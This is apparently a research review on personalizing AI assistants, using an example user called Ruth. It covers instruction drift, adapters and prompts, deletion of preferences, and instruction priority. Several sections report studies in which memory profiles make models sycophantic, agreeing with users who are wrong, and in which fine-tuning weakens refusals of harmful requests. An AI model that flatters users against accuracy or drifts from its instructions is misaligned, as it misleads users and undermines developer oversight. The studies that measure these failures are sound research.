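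The researchers suspected the attention mechanism. Because an attention head's weights always add up to 1, the system message shares that total with a growing conversation. In a smaller Llama model, the system message's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Attention spread evenly over all tokens would have produced a smooth decline. Li and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified transformer, in which the vectors for the model's own words stay close in direction to those already in the prompt, while the user's words add new directions.

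So far, this shows only that attention and adherence fall together. Li and colleagues also intervened on attention directly, with a method that replaces the system message's share π with

π′ = πᵏ

where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to keep the total at 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. This reduced drift. So did repeating the system message before the user's messages, which worked better late in the conversation but took up space in the prompt. Both methods lowered scores on a general-knowledge test as the researchers applied them more strongly. The intervention gives the attention explanation some support, although extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it.

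Newer models also drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large collection of real chats. Each model played eight fictional characters, with the description in the system message throughout. In half of the conversations the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user made ordinary requests taken from PRISM, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut.

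The models stayed in character less well as the conversations grew longer, and on most measures they did worse with ordinary requests than with interviews. Their replies came to resemble those of the same model with no assigned character, rather than becoming erratic, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41 percent. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined somewhat. The conversations fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the character description was still in the prompt. Ruth mostly makes ordinary requests, so on this evidence her answers would gradually return to the model's usual length.

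### Drift in trained behaviour

Behaviour that comes from training can also drift, which matters for weight updates. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions with coding agents, each with up to 2,484 user turns. They copied a session's state at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, the model typically replied that it had no preferences, but after a long session it might answer "Python". A judging model scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner.

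In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real coding text than after meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone can't explain the change. Across all the sessions, the drift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a gradual loss of attention. Coding tools also shorten long histories by summarizing them, but the average drift changed by only 0.03 points across 169 such summaries.

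The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165 points over all 57 sessions, but five judging models disagreed even about its direction. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The models had learned the assistant's usual manner in training, without needing it in the prompt, yet it could still drift, so storing a behaviour in weights doesn't by itself protect it from what the conversation contains.

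### Restating an instruction, or losing it

If a model follows its instructions less closely as a conversation goes on, software can repeat them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, using four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judging models rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Software inserted text at three fixed points in some conditions, and in others whenever the score had moved too far from its starting value.

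| Text inserted | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder to follow the system message | Fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder to follow the system message | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the student | Fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the student | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
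| New instruction about the symptoms that had changed | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift did no better overall than a fixed schedule. The new instructions worked best, but the model that wrote them was given item-by-item scores from the scale used to measure the outcome, so the 87 percent partly reflects tailoring to that scale.

Each insertion stayed in the prompt for one reply, and its effect lasted little longer. When the full description was inserted at fixed points, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals with an insertion and fell by 5.19 over the others, which include the early decline before any insertion. The original description was in the system message throughout, so the insertions probably helped by putting it close to the latest message. If so, the influence of a profile placed directly above each question, as in *POPI*, should fade less than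 that of one in the system message. None of these experiments compares the two placements for user preferences.

Software can also omit the system message. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, which had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had inserted Paul's description when a session started but not when it resumed, although it kept the conversation history. Fraile Navarro recreated the fault in sessions where the agent ran between 1 and 15 automatic checks before a person wrote to it. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the description, for example by ignoring the person or treating the message as meant for Paul. It failed in none of the 20 sessions that had the description in every request. The number of checks did not affect the failure rate. In a follow-up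 test, restoring the description fixed all ten sessions.

The conversation history sometimes made the loss of the description hard to notice. In 20 sessions without the description, the resumed turn followed a chat with a person that referred to Paul often, and the agent never treated Paul as somebody else. In other sessions, the agent seemed to recover after the user corrected it. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of the agents that seemed to have recovered who they were, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. A lost user profile might be just as hard to notice. Ruth's recipes could stay vegetarian while recent messages mentioned her diet, then start to include meat once those messages were no longer recent.

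### Keeping an adapter attached

An adapter acts on every token and takes up no space in the prompt, so its effect might last better than a prompt's in a long conversation, though there is little direct evidence. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used a form of context distillation to turn prompts into LoRA adapters, often in about five minutes. On Li and colleagues' drift test, the adapted models' adherence to their persona stayed nearly constant throughout the dialogue, while the prompted model's declined. The adapted models also expressed the persona more strongly than the prompted model did.

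*Point of Order* (2025) simulated long civic deliberations and measured how easily a classifier could attribute each turn to the right speaker. Between early and late turns, this score changed by an average of 0.128 for models that had only a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons. Some of them became easier to recognize as the simulation went on, probably because the growing transcript increasingly resembled their training data, which would mean that their stability came partly from the prompt.

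Both results favour weight updates, but neither experiment used an adapter trained on a user's own preferences. None of these studies kept such an adapter attached for a hundred rounds or a full coding session, so it is unknown how well its effect would persist.

### Adjusting the strength of a preference

Ruth wants short answers, but not necessarily the shortest possible. A profile can say "fairly short", and the model may or may not respond to the difference. An adapter gives the developer a number to adjust. *To be or not to be?* (2023) distilled a prompt into a LoRA adapter and then scaled its weights, which amounts to

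W = W₀ + sBA

where *s* = 0 gives the original model and *s* = 1 the full effect. Bhargava and colleagues got a similar result by ending training early. A model partly trained on a prompt to be "always sad" wrote moderately sad text, not a mixture of cheerful and miserable replies. Both methods need a separate adapter for each instruction.

*DIAL* (2026) uses one adapter for all instructions. It first defines what following an instruction at strength α should mean for the next token:

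p_α ∝ p₀^(1−α) × p₁^α

Here p₀ is the token's probability without the instruction, p₁ is its probability with the instruction in the prompt, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add to 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and above 1 the instruction has more influence than a prompt would give it. If each venue for Ruth's party were a single token, the bowling alley's share, which is 20 percent without her note and 83 percent with it, would be 53 percent at α = 0.5 and 99 percent at α = 2.

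Computing p_α directly means running the model twice for every token. DIAL trains a small network to approximate it in one run. The model receives only the question, while the network receives the instruction and α. At each token, the network takes the vector *h* from one layer of the model and chooses a direction *u* and a threshold τ. It then computes

h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h) u

This moves *h* just far enough to reach the threshold, or leaves *h* unchanged if it is already past the threshold. A further step adjusts the vector's length. The threshold depends on α, so a higher α can move *h* further. The network can handle new instructions because it has trained on many others, nearly 100,000 in one version. DIAL is therefore a kind of shared training. Its weights contain nothing about Ruth, and her preference remains text, though outside the prompt.

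As DIAL's α rose from 0.5 to 2, judges' scores for how clearly replies expressed a requested concept rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. Telling the model in the prompt how strongly to follow the instruction gave less fine control. In one example, Gemma 2 9B explained vaccines in 227 words without an instruction and in 40 when told to keep it short. With DIAL, it used 144, 40, 26 and 23 words as α increased. DIAL handles exact requirements badly. When an instruction required a specific word at a particular position, DIAL alone succeeded 10.5 percent of the time at α = 2, compared with 89.5 percent for a prompt.

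*DIAL* also reports a test of ten-turn conversations, each with one concept that the replies had to express. The comparison included DIAL-LoRA, a shared LoRA adapter that was trained on the same targets but reads the concept and its strength from a line of text at the start of a reply. The table gives the concept scores out of 2. With no instruction, the score was about 0.16.

| Method | Stated once: turn 1 | Stated once: turn 2 | Stated once: turn 10 | Restated every turn: turn 10 |
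|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| DIAL-LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | – |
| Prompt and DIAL | – | – | – | 1.62 |

DIAL-LoRA collapsed because its adapter had learned to follow a line of text, and from the second turn there was no such line before its reply. The adapter never contained the concept, so the collapse is not evidence that adapters forget. A private adapter has its user's preferences in its weights and would not fail in this way.

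Much of DIAL's lead over the prompt comes from how often the system applies the instruction. Even when the instruction was stated only once, DIAL's network went on using it at every token. The prompt recovers most of its strength when software restates it every turn.

Even so, DIAL lost more than half of its effect by the tenth turn. It had trained only on single questions. When half of the training examples began with unrelated earlier conversation, its overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over the ten turns. The original version scored 0.75 at turn 10. Many per-user adapters also train on separate question-and-reply pairs, so they may have the same weakness, and longer training examples may fix it.

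### Ruth starts to eat fish

In March, Ruth tells the assistant that she now eats fish. If her preferences are stored as text in the prompt, software replaces "Ruth is vegetarian" with "Ruth eats fish but not meat", and the next request includes the new line. If the system also keeps a summarized profile, it has to update that too, or the model will receive both versions.

Deciding whether to make the change can be harder than making it. If Ruth had only asked for a salmon recipe, she might have wanted it for a guest. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) presents CORE, a system that maintains beliefs about the user, tracks its confidence in them and controls when new evidence may revise them. On two dialogue benchmarks, CORE's replies suited users better than those of models trained by supervised fine-tuning or DPO, or of systems that retrieved past remarks. The paper argues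 that having access to the evidence is not enough to determine whether a later remark should change the system's beliefs.

An adapter has no line of text to edit, but the developer could train it further, on fish recipes. Bhargava and colleagues tried something similar with contradictory facts, baking in first that Joe Biden was staying in the 2024 presidential race and then that he was dropping out. Baking them in the opposite order gave a different result. Order must matter for later information to replace earlier information, but this preliminary test does not show that the second statement fully replaced the first. There is also little evidence from parametric memories, because ProTTT's joined histories contained no contradictions and DPPM needed a separate path to represent changes.

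A more reliable method is to discard the adapter and train another on a corrected history. Someone then has to decide which old examples still apply, keeping Ruth's choices of lentils over steak but removing her choices of lentils over salmon. With a hypernetwork, the developer can correct her profile and generate a new adapter in under a second, but old records that the software retrieves along with the profile may still describe her as a vegetarian.

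The developer could also leave the adapter unchanged and add a note to the prompt. Suppose the adapter has divided the odds of a fish recipe by 20. If the two effects multiply, a note that multiplies the odds by 20 only brings them back to the base model's level, so Ruth would get fish about as often as a user who had stated no preference.

### Deleting the preference

In April, Ruth asks the assistant to delete the note about her diet. Removing the line from the store is easy, but copies may remain in her profile, in saved conversations and in backups. If the extraction step later runs over an old conversation, it may write the note again. Once every copy is gone, the assistant has no information about her diet and may well suggest meals with chicken.

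With a private adapter, the developer can delete everything at once by removing *BA*, which restores the original model. But this also removes Ruth's dislike of jazz and her preference for short answers. To remove only her diet, the developer has to train a new adapter without the food examples, and some of the remaining examples, such as her restaurant bookings, may still reveal what she eats.

Deletion is hardest when Ruth's data has also shaped weights that other people use. In the hybrid model in *PRISM-X*, for example, deleting one person's learned vectors would leave that person's influence on the shared weights. A hypernetwork whose training data included Ruth's has the same problem. *Personalized Pieces* builds new users' adapters from parts of existing ones, so if Ruth's adapter was among them, parts of it would stay in use after she left.

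The only certain remedy is to retrain the shared weights without her data. This would take about seven and a half hours for Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork, but a large assistant would need far more computation. Machine unlearning methods adjust the weights to approximate this retraining with less computation. The developer then has to show that the unlearning worked, which is difficult because one person's data among thousands usually has little visible effect on the replies.

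### Inspecting what the system has stored

Anyone with access to the store can read a text note, and so can Ruth if the application displays it. But a stored note may not be in the prompt. Paul's description was still in its file while the agent was failing. Fraile Navarro had to read the software's source code and log its requests to discover that the system message had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn. A useful inspection page would therefore show both what the system saved and what the model received. With DIAL, the instruction isn't in the prompt, so a safety filter that checks only prompts would miss it.

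Ruth and the developer can't read her preferences in an adapter's numbers, but they can ask the same questions with and without the adapter and compare the answers. This would reveal her dislike of jazz if somebody thought to ask about music. No set of questions can establish that the adapter encodes nothing else. Park and colleagues had their adapted models write the user's profile, which is closer to a direct reading, but *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* found that private adapters can produce confident but made-up claims about their users.

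### Moving to a new model

When the company replaces its model, it can give Ruth's profile to the new one unchanged. The profile may affect the new model differently, because models vary a lot in how well they follow instructions and how soon they drift, so the developer needs to repeat its tests.

An adapter's matrices are sized to fit one model's layers. Even if the new model's layers are the same size, *BA* was trained as a correction to the old *W₀*, and there is no reason to expect the same effect on different weights. The developer has to train a new adapter from Ruth's history, or retrain the hypernetwork and generate one. If the developer deleted her history to protect her privacy and kept only the adapter, it could use the old model with her adapter attached to write training examples for the new one. It would have to do this before retiring the old model, and the new adapter would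 learn the old one's mistakes.

DIAL must train a new network for each base model, which took between 30 and 150 GPU-hours for the six models tested on the larger set of instructions. The new network can then take every user's existing text as input.

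## Measurements of side effects

A preference should change only the answers it is relevant to. A user's dislike of jazz should affect which bar the assistant recommends, but not how it explains a tax form or whether it tells the user that they treated a friend badly. Researchers look for side effects by comparing a personalized model with the same model before personalization, on questions where the preference should make no difference.

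### An adapter's effect on unrelated text

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) measured how much private adapters disturb a model's predictions on text unrelated to the user. For each of 20 invented users, Li trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on personal facts, such as the name of the user's doctor, and attached it to a model with 1.22 billion parameters. Li then computed bits per byte on a 262,000-token sample of unrelated text. Bits per byte is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text, so a lower figure means better prediction.

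The adapters raised this figure by an average of 1.784, from about 0.73, with increases ranging from 0.44 to 3.74. The average increase lowered the probability that the model gave to a typical byte from about 60 percent to 18 percent. For 17 of the 20 users, the adapted model was also worse than the original at indirect questions, such as where to go for a heart check-up, which require reasoning from a stored fact.

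The LoRA formula explains why the change spreads. For any internal vector *x*, an adapted layer outputs

W₀x + BAx

The second term applies whether or not the text concerns the user. Training moves the weights in the directions that most easily raise the probability of the doctor's name, and the model also uses those directions for other text. When Li taught a smaller model a single fact with LoRA, the model's internal signals changed at every position and in every layer, and they also changed for the unrelated words "The capital of France is".

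Li's alternative stores facts in a memory table built into the model, a design called Engram. At certain layers, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers. The model fetches those rows and adds their contents to its signals:

h′ = h + αVe

Here *h* is the signal before the lookup, *e* is the retrieved content, *V* is a learned matrix, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that the model computes from *h* and *e*. To store a fact, Li changes only the roughly 16 rows that the fact's trigger phrase points to. In a test of 16 facts, this raised α at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99 and changed nothing at other positions, where the model still read the same rows. Across the 20 users, the edits raised bits per byte on unrelated text by only 0.00005.

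The table is precise because it responds only to particular wording. A paraphrase therefore needs its own rows, and the table can't combine two facts to answer a question about where the user's doctor works. These limits would matter more for preferences, which Li did not test. Ruth's dislike of jazz affects questions about bars, birthday presents and weekends in New Orleans, and no single phrase occurs in all of them. She also prefers short answers, and for that preference she wants a change that affects every reply.

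The damage also depended on the base model. Li trained private adapters on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that had been tuned to follow instructions. At most 20 percent of users' adapted models got worse at indirect questions, and average scores rose by 0.088 to 0.217. Li thinks the disturbance is always there, but that a strong model can answer well despite it. The small model was also trained intensively, with 1,500 steps for each fact. An adapter trained lightly on Ruth's past choices might disturb unrelated text much less.

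### Personal training and safety

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Training on a user's preference data might weaken this behaviour, because the data rarely includes refusals. Even training on harmless data sometimes has this effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of two models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, though less than training on harmful data did.

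Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found something different in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, using the same mathematics problems and Llama model, among others. They trained four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model, at 1 billion parameters, was less safe on average. A developer who trains each adapter for only a pass or two might therefore stop when harmful replies are most common.

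Some apparent safety losses are measurement errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions. These models then answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automated judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The results also varied with the benchmark and judge used.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the losses to damage to a refusal mechanism near the model's output, which would explain why safety is easy both to lose and to restore. The format of the training data may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation tended to reduce safety the most. A user who likes bulleted answers would supply many such examples.

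These studies trained models on tasks, not on one person's preferences. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer by fitting reward models to individual users' choices, most of them simulated. The researchers then tested whether these models could still pick the better reply in general comparisons. Scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 percent, a loss the researchers call the personalization tax. An assistant trained with such a reward model might become less safe, but the study tested only the reward models.

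The side effects may also depend on what the user prefers. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on warm replies made a model less accurate and 11 percentage points more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In the paper's own tests, a model trained on generic warmth complied with harmful requests in a friendly tone. Training on replies written with a less agreeable persona produced refusals that were still warm. If Ruth wants a friendly assistant, her training examples should probably include some friendly disagreement.

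### Memory and agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2026) tested whether text about a user has a similar effect. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a study chatbot their everyday questions, producing an average of 90 queries and 34,000 tokens per person. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

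The table shows the share of replies that were sycophantic without any context, and the change in percentage points when the prompt included either a participant's conversations or a memory profile that a model distilled from them.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
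| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt that contained the profile also told the model to personalize its reply, so the experiment can't show how much a profile would do without that instruction. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information, and two other results support them. How accurately a model understood the participant's personality made no significant difference where they measured it, and invented conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models.

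Political bias depended more on how well the model understood the user. Participants rated how closely the model's explanations of policy matched their own views. Adding their conversations to the prompt had no significant effect on average, but it moved the explanations closer to a participant's politics when the model had inferred those politics correctly.

Memory systems may make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception while talking to an assistant. Models that used a memory system were more sycophantic than models that read the chat history itself. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chat, possibly because it keeps the user's claim but drops the assistant's correction.

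### Tracing the pressure to agree

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement. The researchers, mostly at Meta, wrote 3,298 test messages for simulated users and looked for pressure to agree in human preference data, in training and in prompts.

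In the preference data, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Training on people's choices in general therefore seems to make a model only slightly more flattering. But if an adapter is trained on Ruth's choices alone and she usually picks the reply that flatters her, DPO will reward flattery.

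In the training experiment, the team used reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. An automated judge scored its replies against written criteria that emphasized either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. The criteria for social harmony, which another language model wrote, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites and 37.9 percent with a neutral judge. The gap grew throughout training. However, the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to have this effect. With 20 random values, the results went in both directions.

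Adding a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user to the prompt, directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect came from the profile's content rather than from the extra text.

The profile had a weaker effect when it was further from the message. It added 3.87 points when 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding separated the two, and 1.82 when a conversation about the user separated them, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information. Persona instructions similarly fade over a conversation. Moving Ruth's profile next to each question might therefore make the model follow her preferences more reliably but also defer more to her mistakes.

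The larger figure for profiles doesn't show that prompts cause more sycophancy than weight updates. The training experiment used one small model and general virtues rather than a user's preferences, and nobody trained a private adapter.

### Preferences in the wrong place

Agreement is one form of over-personalization, the use of a preference or personal fact where it does not help or does not belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize such cases. Given a question and a stored preference, a model had to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it to support an answer that also included general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. For instance, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. A similarity search will probably retrieve the preference, but an assistant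 that follows it will recommend tracks that keep the user awake.

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the question came with one preference.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

When they should have ignored the preference, three of the four models scored below the 33 percent expected from random guessing, even though the prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied. Given several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly 73 percent of the time, while the models did so between 2 and 6 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table supports this only in part, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B,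 had the lowest score.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* doesn't establish which kind of text causes the most trouble. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in four settings: with no personal information, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. It scored replies from 0 to 100, with higher being better, on whether they avoided irrelevant personal details, how many of the options useful to that particular user they mentioned, and how well they resisted sycophancy. Omitting steak for a vegetarian would not lower the second score.

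| Measure | Model | No personal information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 15.6 |
| Avoiding irrelevant details | GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Useful options mentioned | GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 |
| Resisting sycophancy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |

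Profiles caused most of the harm, although the amount varied greatly between models. The preference stated in the profile directly affected the opinions in the replies. Reversing it switched 94.8 percent of the replies in that test to the opposite side.

However, the comparison favours retrieval. A router first decided whether the question needed it, so the model may often have received no conversations. The profiles were also much fuller than Ruth's three preferences, with ten attributes that included the user's health, finances and emotional state.

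Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that retrieval can do considerable harm too. Their 1,700 test cases cover irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a system that summarizes and organizes what it stores. The memory systems retrieved notes even when none was relevant, and the models gave each token of those notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question.

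Just over half of the *OP-Bench* cases test for repetition by measuring how similar the answers a user receives to related questions are. A low score on these cases is not always a fault. Ruth's recipes, for example, should resemble one another somewhat because they should all be short and vegetarian.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report the highest failure rates. They placed sets of 4 to 16 memories in the system message and tested 18 models. The median failure rate was 97.8 percent on tests for sycophancy and 53 percent on tests for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory about one part of life distorts an answer about another. It was only 16.5 percent on tests where the model needed a memory to answer well.

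The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures don't estimate how often memory causes trouble in everyday use. They also counted a leakage or sycophancy test as failed if any of three replies was bad, so a model could fail 53 percent of the tests even if only 18 percent of its replies were bad. When they swapped the memories between test cases at random, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their earlier level.

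*PersistBench* is more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of leakage (4 percent) and sycophancy (59 percent), but failed to use a helpful memory 23 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to do so only 2 percent of the time, but had higher rates of leakage (18 percent) and sycophancy (87.5 percent). Across all the models, skill at using helpful memories was only weakly related to avoiding leakage and sycophancy, so developers can infer little about over-personalization from a high score on a preference-following benchmark.

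### Remedies

Most remedies for over-personalization either remove memories before the model answers or tell the model to use them more selectively. The table lists the results of several of these remedies.

| Remedy | Source | Improvement | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include only memories above 60% similarity to the question | Pulipaka and colleagues | Leakage fell from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
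| Have a second model select the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | Leakage fell from 50% to 31% | Sycophancy barely changed; failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27% |
| Have the model first consider whether the personal information is necessary (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Wang and colleagues | Score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0 | Useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 without personalization |
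| Filter or compress memories after retrieval | Hu, Long and colleagues | Scores rose by up to 20% | The methods with the largest gains often weakened recall, by up to 8.5% |

The strict similarity threshold worked mainly by removing nearly all the memories. Similarity doesn't reliably indicate whether a preference applies. For example, the note about rhythmic music is similar to the question about sleep audio, even though the preference doesn't apply there.

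Pulipaka and colleagues also tried different instructions. Telling the model to ignore memories by default reduced failures but suppressed useful personalization. They got a better balance with a prompt that software had refined using examples of failures. Its instructions are to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and not to treat the user's opinions as facts.

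Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, asks why the user phrased the question as they did. It applies Bayes' rule to the user's intent:

P(intent | question, memory) ∝ P(question | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose Ruth asks for a playlist for her father and mentions that he used to play in a jazz band. She would have little reason to mention the band if she wanted the playlist to follow her own taste. The first factor on the right is therefore higher for the intent "ignore my dislike of jazz", and the assistant should include some jazz. RP-Reasoner improved the accuracy of models' decisions by about 35 percent and reduced the severity of errors in their replies by 26 percent. It also fixed nearly 80 percent of a set of bad replies from a large commercial assistant. Because the set included no good replies, we can't use that result to estimate how often the method makes good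 replies worse.

For weight updates, researchers try to restrict what training can change. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, computes the difference between a model's weights before and after its original safety and instruction training. If an adapter's correction points too far from that difference, SafeLoRA projects the correction onto it. *RefusalGuard* instead preserves the internal structure behind refusals during training. On the mathematics problems, it kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive accuracy. Neither method is designed to stop an adapter from changing harmless answers on unrelated subjects.

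### Misapplied text and weights that always act

A note about Ruth in the prompt mainly causes trouble when the model applies it to an unrelated question. The mistake is often visible, as when an answer about tax mentions her diet, and leaving the note out prevents it. An adapter adds *BAx* at every token, whatever the subject, and there is no text for the model to ignore. It may make answers slightly worse on many subjects, and Ruth would have no reason to connect this with her taste in food.

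In practice, the two kinds of harm overlap. Prompt text can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a profile lowered accuracy on general-knowledge and mathematics questions by up to 4.3 percent. An adapter can also misapply a preference. If its training examples always paired Ruth's questions about food with vegetarian recipes, it may suggest one even when she is cooking for a brother who loves steak.

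Developers therefore need to test the two methods differently. They can best test preferences given as text with questions that seem related to a preference but aren't, like the one about sleep audio. For an adapter, they also need to compare answers with and without it on a broad sample of unrelated questions and unsafe requests. None of these studies applied the same preferences both ways and ran both sets of tests, so they don't show which method does more harm overall.

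A developer could limit an adapter's side effects by detaching it for some questions. This requires judging relevance, as retrieval does, but a single adapter contains all of a user's preferences, so they must all be detached together. Detaching Ruth's adapter for a question about tax would keep her taste in music and food from affecting the answer, but would probably also make the answer longer than she likes.

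## Tests in which user preferences conflict with developer instructions

A model that follows all of its user's preferences can still be wrong, because the developer may have ruled some of them out. Suppose Ruth, who is learning Spanish, has set her account with an online shop to casual Spanish, but the shop has told its assistant to answer in formal English. The assistant can't do both, so it needs a rule for which instruction takes priority.

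### Who outranks whom

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave, ranks instructions by five levels of authority. Root rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm, rank highest and apply to everyone. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by developer instructions and then user instructions. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that even an implied request can override. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing.

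An instruction has the same level of authority as the message that contains it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, or the later one if their authority is equal. It should therefore follow the shop's instructions over Ruth's, but only where the two conflict. If Ruth also prefers short answers and the shop has no rule about length, the model should reply briefly and in formal English.

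OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. In one of its examples, the assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports news. In another, a maths tutor keeps giving hints after the student demands the full solution. A shop can likewise require replies in a particular language. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the ranking of developer instructions above user preferences in the August 2026 update to the Model Spec.

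Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar order: Anthropic, then operators (its word for developers), then users. Users can adjust Claude's behaviour only within the limits that operators allow. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't make it work against them, and Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. By that standard, the shop's assistant may refuse to speak Spanish but should tell Ruth that it can't help her in that language.

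### The rank of a saved preference

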